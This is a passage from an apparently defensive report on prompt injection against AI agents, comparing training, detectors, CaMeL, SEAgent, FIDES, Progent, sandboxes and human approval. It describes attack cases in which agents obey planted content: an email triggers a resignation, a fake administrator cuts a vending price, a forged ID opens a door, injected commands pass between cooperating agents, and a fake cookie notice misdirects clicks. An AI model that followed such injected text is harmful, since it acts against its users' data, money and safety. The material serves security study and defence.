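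The automated attack could make up to 800 attempts on each scenario, and it received the agent's responses and the detector's scores. A stranger who emails the mail assistant has none of these advantages. But he could practise on his own copy of the assistant if he knew or guessed which model and detector the owner used, and earlier experiments found that many attacks that work on one model also work on others. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and gave little weight to the resources needed to break it. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

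### Feeding new attacks back into training

Image recognition researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. Training on a fixed set of doctored images failed against new ones, and only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful protection. Agent developers now do this with automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for attacks on another.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for its browser agent. The attacker model tries each attack in a simulator, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack. One attack was an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all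 Atlas users.

OpenAI trained its later attacker, GPT-Red, alongside the models it was attacking. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). On a copy of the 2025 injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

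OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 has one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model had four months earlier. One class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 0.05% of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals, which is evidence that the model doesn't resist attacks merely by doing less.

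These are large improvements, but the 0.05% comes from tests against GPT-Red, whose attacks were used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before it trained GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red had not been trained against the finished model. A new attacker that was might do better, as the one trained against the finished IH-Challenge model did. When Wallace and colleagues held back whole scenarios and classes of attack from the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks. They had chosen attacks that had worked before, so a typical attacker would do worse. The paper calls robustness "far from solved".

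### When more attacks are the same attack

Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it has little incentive to look for another. OpenAI noticed in earlier work that such attackers often repeat known strategies. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many different defenders produced more varied attacks.

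In *PIPETTE*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defence. They ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. Zorz (2026) reported on the study for Help Net Security in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

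The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the PISmith copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer copy in 11. Both copies were retrained, so the comparison does not show that retraining made the agent easier to hijack than leaving it alone.

The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method. But those differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from the first comparison, where the gap of eight tasks could still be partly due to chance.

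He and his colleagues think repetition is the likely cause. They sorted the attacks by technique and measured how well each collection's techniques accounted for a set of attacks from elsewhere. Both collections kept growing but soon stopped improving on this measure. Both programs had rules to encourage variety, but an attacker could satisfy them by changing the wording.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, the most of the three. Training on them in the same way cut the worst result to 8 of 40 tasks. A large collection is therefore not a problem in itself, but a vendor that advertises training on thousands of attacks should say how many different techniques they include.

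Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against each of three models trained with PIPETTE's full method. However, they used general attack programs with no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so nobody has yet tested the method properly by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Developers do not claim that these methods are guaranteed to work. OpenAI compares injection to online scams, which persist despite efforts to stop them, and argues that its loop can make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly".

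OpenAI's paid attackers succeeded in 1.5% of attempts on GPT-5 Mini, 0.4% after the training and 0.2% with the second model checking. At those rates, an attacker needs on average about 67, 250 and 500 attempts for each success. A person who has to think of each attempt would probably give up or pick an easier target.

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, successful attacks typically took 14 attempts against the ordinary Llama model and 37 against Meta SecAlign. MELON roughly doubled the number for GPT-5 Mini, from 58 to 110. These defences made attacks harder, but a program can make 110 attempts on a practice copy, so the extra work will not deter anyone who expects to get a customer's bank details.

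The argument that defenses help by making attacks take more effort is much stronger when failures have consequences. If the harness blocks the sender and warns the owner after each failure, an attacker with a 0.4% chance of success per attempt needs, on average, about 250 addresses to succeed once.

### False alarms

Warning the owner is only useful if she reads the warnings. Suppose she gets 100 emails a day and one in 10,000 contains a planted command. Her filter catches 90% of planted commands and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails, which sounds accurate. Over 1,000 days, the results would be roughly as follows:

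| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with a planted command | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary emails | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

She gets about one warning a day, and only 9 of the 1,009 warnings (0.9%) are real. If the harness asks her about each one, she will probably have learned to click "allow" long before the first real attack. If it deletes whatever the filter flags, she loses about one ordinary email a day, and some of those are from customers.

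In general, the share of warnings that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of emails that contain an attack, d is the share of attacks the filter catches and f is the share of ordinary emails it flags. For half of her warnings to be real, f would have to fall to about one ordinary email in 11,000. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows for mailboxes. If 1% of emails contained an attack, close to the rate Check Point reported for prompts, the same filter would be right about half the time.

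An attacker can make this worse by adapting. If his emails get past the filter nine times out of ten, it catches one attack instead of nine over 1,000 days, and she still gets all 1,000 false alarms.

Filters can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks, but the measured loss varies. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%. On the same benchmark, He and colleagues found no loss with Qwen3-4B, so the loss seems to depend on the model and the set-up as well as on the detector.

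Detectors can also help an attacker when they correctly identify an attack. Those that He and colleagues tested discard the entire tool result in which they find one. Under one attack, PromptGuard let only 0.24% of attempts through, but Qwen3-4B completed just 16% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 32% without it. If the mail assistant fetches the morning's mail as a single result, a stranger could keep all of it out of the owner's summary by sending one crude command that the filter is sure to catch.

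### What there is to recognise

These defences work best against crude injected commands. Most of the injections researchers have found on public websites follow a few templates, and training on known attacks prepares a model for these. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the models He and colleagues trained. OpenAI says that most attempts it knows of to extract data from ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse.

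Attacks with a plausible pretext are much harder for a model or filter to detect. Many of the successful attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked like routine office procedure, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of real office mail. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that the same email can be plain information in one conversation and an instruction in another, depending on what the user has asked for.

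Ranking the sources does not help an agent tell a lie from the truth when both arrive as tool results. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with a task, prompts the agent to use its own judgement when the ranking does not resolve a contradiction.

Training on instruction levels could make the mail assistant more vulnerable to the impostor who texts it. The harness passes on his text as a user message, which outranks anything the assistant reads in the mailbox. If the real owner emailed a warning that someone was impersonating her, an assistant that followed those levels perfectly would put the impostor's orders above her warning. Training against the deception itself, as in the SEA scam tests, does help.

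Training and filters don't affect attacks that bypass the model, such as the one on Langflow's server, because the attacker sends no text to the model.

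## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The owner of the mail assistant can also prepare for attacks that deceive it. The software around the model can refuse a harmful action even if the model has been tricked into attempting it. This defence doesn't have to recognise attacks, so an attacker gains little by rewording a command. But it must correctly identify the actions a task needs, and it blocks legitimate work when it misses one.

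### How CaMeL works

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads text from outside sources. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores each result under a name such as "email summary 1", which the privileged model can use without seeing the contents.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to send a contract to the customer who asked for it this morning:

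1. The privileged model sees only her request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the morning's mail, find the customer's address in it, fetch the contract, send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To find the address, it passes the mail to the quarantined model, which has to answer with an email address and nothing else.
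3. The interpreter records that the address came from the mail. Anything the program derives from the address inherits that record.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. It always lets the program read mail, but lets it send only to addresses the owner trusts. For any other address, it asks her.

Suppose one of the morning's messages is an email from a stranger. If it tells the assistant to forward the owner's correspondence, it may deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards anything. If the email instead gives a false address for the customer, the quarantined model may return that address, and Willison's original design would then send the contract to the stranger. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where data came from, so when an address comes from an email and is not one the owner trusts, it stops and asks the owner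 before sending the contract.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add steps to the program.

### What CaMeL does not prevent

If the owner only wants a summary, the program contains no send call for an attacker to misuse, but the summary can still be false. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that an email could tell the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The email could also insert a false report, such as the one about the approved invoice.

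CaMeL also trusts whoever makes the request, so when the impostor texts the assistant, the privileged model writes a program that sends him the contract. A policy that accepts any address in the user's request will allow this. Restricting recipients to a fixed list of customers' addresses will block it.

CaMeL relies on its policies more than its two-model design suggests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. In another case, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

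The smart-home agent that gave an attacker access to the front door was running CaMeL. Ji and colleagues only had to change the ID that the agent's plan passed to the door, not the plan itself. A policy against using IDs from messages would have blocked this attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, because her daughter's ID came from a message too. Paying a bill according to a document is the same kind of task, since a record of origin shows that an account number came from an invoice but not whether the invoice is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems leave much the same few cases unresolved, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

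Several CaMeL agents working together can lose the guarantee that each has alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, asked a group of three agents to summarise job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted command to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the command, but put the summary containing it into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it planned to send the email as well. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were not adapted to the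 defences, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the reasoning behind multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence for it than the test result.

Attackers can also exploit the branches in the plan of an agent that operates a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan before anything appeared on the screen, with branches for events such as a cookie notice. An attacker could then draw a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent would follow the matching branch and click through to the attacker's site. Policies help less here than with an action like "send email", which means the same thing everywhere, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

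### What CaMeL costs

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks, and they had an interest in the result.

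Peters-Gill and colleagues had less reason to make CaMeL look bad. They tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. They had set no policies, so these losses come from planning without seeing tool results and don't include any caused by the interpreter refusing actions. Most failures occurred because only a tool's result revealed that the task needed another step. An ordinary agent would have added the step, but a CaMeL agent could not.

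CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the time spent writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model for each piece of outside text. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process results it will never see.

### SEAgent's labels and rules

SEAgent, a defence by Ji and colleagues, lets the agent choose each step as it goes. It gives every tool five labels, which record what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, whether its output is private, and whether anyone has vetted that output. It also labels agents and databases. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each movement of information. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against a list of rules. Each rule pairs a path through the graph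 with an action, which is to block the call, allow it or ask the user. The most specific matching rule applies, and if none matches, the call goes ahead.

One of the rules SEAgent was tested with blocks any path from unvetted external information to a tool that writes or executes something with moderate or high potential for harm. In the mail assistant, incoming mail would count as unvetted external information, and sending mail would probably count as at least moderately harmful. SEAgent would therefore stop the assistant from obeying a planted command to forward the owner's correspondence, but it would also stop it from sending a customer his contract after reading his request.

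The owner could change the rule from "block" to "ask". She would then see the path that triggered it and could refuse, allow the call once, or always allow that pattern. Always allowing it is convenient but dangerous. With a permanent exception for the path from incoming mail to the send tool, a command in a stranger's email could make the agent send messages to anyone without her approval, unless the exception also limits the recipients.

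In tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that gives each tool its own model and flags any call outside a central planner's plan. When the attacker had doctored a database and a poisoned passage reached IsolateGPT's planner, attacks succeeded 43% to 55% of the time, depending on the type of harm. None succeeded against SEAgent, because its rules apply to databases as well as tools. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies or untrusted agents, so the evidence for those is a case study.

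They measured usefulness on API-Bank, a different benchmark. The table shows the share of tool calls that matched the reference answer.

| Tools the task needs | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% |

SEAgent reduces performance only slightly on API-Bank, but that test does not measure how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same rules would block. In a second test, with SEAgent's memory system switched on, correct calls fell from 74% to 50% on tasks that need two tools.

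The zero also depends on correct labels and on tools from a trusted supplier. A model proposed the labels and people checked them. SEAgent's only two false alarms on API-Bank involved a Wikipedia tool, and Ji and colleagues suggest avoiding them by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, and OpenAI gives an edited Wikipedia article as its example of an early prompt injection. Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool would probably also have been labelled as trusted before it began sending instructions to agents that used it.

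### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe, also labels data and checks rules before each action, but it tries to keep untrusted text out of the agent's context for longer. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text. For example, it can ask whether an email requests a meeting and see only a yes or no. An attacker can still falsify that answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new command to the planner.

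Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 real attack successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without rules, and none against FIDES with rules. An ordinary agent with the same rules also stopped every attack, but FIDES completed more tasks under those rules. Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, FIDES completed 50% of its tasks with the rules, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with them and 84% without. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead under the rules grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

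*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent's tool calls instead of tracking data. A model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. These rules are in effect a guess at the minimal set T_q. As the agent gathers information, the model may propose new rules, which a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares with the old ones. New rules that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any that add permissions need approval.

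Suppose the owner asks her agent to work through a to-do list emailed by a colleague. The tasks are to summarise recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs new permissions, which she approves. One of the recent messages contains a command to forward her inbox. Even if that command deceives the model that writes the rules, the solver detects that the new rules would add a permission, and she can refuse it.

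Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks, although Shi and colleagues simulated a user who approved every request. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success fell to zero. Progent did worse in the *SecureClaw* rerun. SecureClaw allowed 20 fewer successful attacks than Progent, so Progent must have allowed at least 20 of 629, or about 3%.

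Progent has also been tested against adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite injections repeatedly, using only feedback on whether each had worked. In tests on agents based on GPT-4o mini, five defences had kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero, but the rewritten attacks broke through all of them except Progent. Against the filter PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. This is good evidence for Progent, but it covers only agents based on one small model, and the attacking model was not given information about which defence was in use.

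Progent's model writes rules that permit whatever the request requires, so if an impostor asks for a contract, the rules will permit sending it. Progent also does not address attacks that change only what the agent tells its user.

### Sandboxes, credentials and network limits

Most companies can restrict an agent with controls that they already use for other software. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small test of an agent without such controls. The agent, based on GPT-5.1, had five tools, including a command line, and ran ten times in each of four situations. It obtained secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs, and followed commands planted in a project's files in nine. In four runs it used the command line for a job that needed only the file tools. Simple measures, such as removing the secrets before the agent started, substantially reduced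 the unsafe behaviour. Ten runs per situation with one agent can show that a risk is real, but only roughly how large it is.

A sandbox limits the damage from both a deceived model and a software flaw, because it blocks access to forbidden files whatever the reason for the attempt. But an attacker can still use the channels it leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email, which an attacker can trick into sending sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandboxed agent can also start work outside its sandbox. Goel describes agents that trigger automated build and release processes, which often hold production passwords that the agent lacks. Cline's issue-reading agent was connected to such a process through a shared store of files.

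Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can steal or misuse. The harness can give the agent a short-lived token that covers only what the current user may do, instead of one password with access to everything. The mail assistant could hold a read-only token while it summarises and get one for sending only when the owner asks for a reply. An intruder who copied the read-only token could read her mail until the token expired but could not write to her customers. The main drawback is the engineering work of issuing and renewing tokens, and a token that is too narrow also interrupts legitimate work.

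Limits on outgoing connections directly target data theft. They work best when the list of permitted destinations is short and no outsider can receive data at any of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's connectors both failed to meet this condition. OpenAI's Safe Url checks what is being sent as well as where it is going. When ChatGPT is about to open a web address, Safe Url checks whether the address contains information from the conversation. If it does, Safe Url either shows the user exactly what would be sent or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same check covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches in Deep Research. OpenAI's article gives no figures for how many leaks Safe Url catches. Safe Url would not stop the mail assistant from attaching a contract to an email, because no web address is involved.

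David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises limiting the consequences of confusion, which points to the same controls. In December 2025 OWASP, a foundation known for its ranking of web security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The list begins with hijacked goals, misused tools, and abused identities and privileges. Companies can use it to check that they have considered each risk, but it is not a technical standard that an agent can pass or fail.

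### Asking a person

Nearly all of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules do not settle a case. Goel rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations but the worst for speed and autonomy, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

The evidence for approval fatigue among users of agents is weaker than its reputation suggests. Goel names the problem without measuring it. CaMeL's developers list it among their system's limitations, and Willison illustrates it with Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. That story shows that experts make mistakes when tired, but Hunt's tiredness came from jet lag rather than repeated approval requests.

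Still, a designer can reduce the number of approval requests without knowing exactly how fast users' attention fades. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. At that rate, an agent that changed its rules 50 times a day would ask for approval about three times. Progent also stayed fairly safe with a careless user, which is better than needing a careful user every time. When the simulated user approved everything, attack success rose only from zero to 1.0%.

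The person must also be able to answer the question. The mail assistant's owner can judge "Send the Miller contract to this address?" if she knows the customer's address. The homeowner in Ji and colleagues' test would have had to distinguish her daughter's ID from an attacker's, which few people could do from memory.

### Is the agent still worth having?

One objection to strict limits is that they stop agents from handling whatever comes up, which is what people deploy them to do. Some designers openly accept this loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs "explicitly prevent [agents] from solving arbitrary tasks".

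The objection is serious because the measured losses are large. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50% of its tasks, while an unrestricted agent completed 84%. Foerster and colleagues' screen-operating agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models. A company that lost a third of its agent's work might reasonably give up either the agent or the defence.

But the losses vary by task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks do, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in the chat service. Like most of the tasks, the mail assistant's summary takes the same steps whatever the messages say, so strict rules should barely reduce its usefulness to the owner.

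Strict limits do the most harm to tasks in which the user lets a document determine the action, as in "do what this email asks". Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often on such requests than on ones that name the action. They also note that people typically use agents for loosely specified work. The objection is therefore right that strict limits remove something people want, but much of what they remove is the agent's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads, which attackers also need.

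Better models recover part of the loss. The loss under CaMeL was smaller with the strongest models, and FIDES improved when o1 replaced GPT-4o. But better models cannot recover all of it, because even a perfect planner cannot base its plan on a message it hasn't read. When a task depends on such a message, the owner must either approve the steps herself or accept the risk.

The table sets these defences beside the ones from earlier sections. "Limits" means that an attack can succeed but does less damage.

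| Defence | Impostor | Planted command | Software flaw | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and filters | Helps if the training covers deception | Stops most crude attacks | No effect | False alarms, some lost tasks | Adaptive attacks broke most of 12 defences |
| Sender's ID checked by the harness | Blocks false names, not stolen accounts | No effect | No effect | May lock out the real owner | Case studies |
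| CaMeL with policies | Blocks only if the policy limits recipients | Blocks new actions, not false content | No effect | 13 to 22 points of task completion even without policies | 0 of 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* rerun |
| FIDES | Blocks only if a rule covers the action | Blocks actions that break a rule | No effect | Completion of 50%, against 84% unrestricted | No rule-breaking attack succeeded for Costa and colleagues |
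| SEAgent | Blocks only if a rule covers the path | Blocks paths that match a rule | No effect | Small on API-Bank, unmeasured on AgentDojo | 0% attack success for Ji and colleagues |
| Progent | No effect if the impostor's request sets the rules | Blocks calls outside the rules | No effect | Small in its developers' tests | 1.0% attack success for Shi and colleagues; held against adaptive attacks on one model |
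| Sandbox and network limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Blocks some legitimate work | Disclosed flaws, few controlled tests |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Engineering, some interruptions | Incidents and design arguments |
| Safe Url | Little effect | Blocks or reveals leaks through links | No effect | Occasional questions | OpenAI's description, without figures |
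| Human approval | Works if the question reaches the real owner | Works if she reads it and can judge | Works only if the flaw cannot switch it off | Time and attention | Attack success fell from 1.0% to 0% with Progent |
| Patching | No effect | Closes particular leaks | Blocks the known flaw | Prompt updates | Copilot and Langflow fixes |
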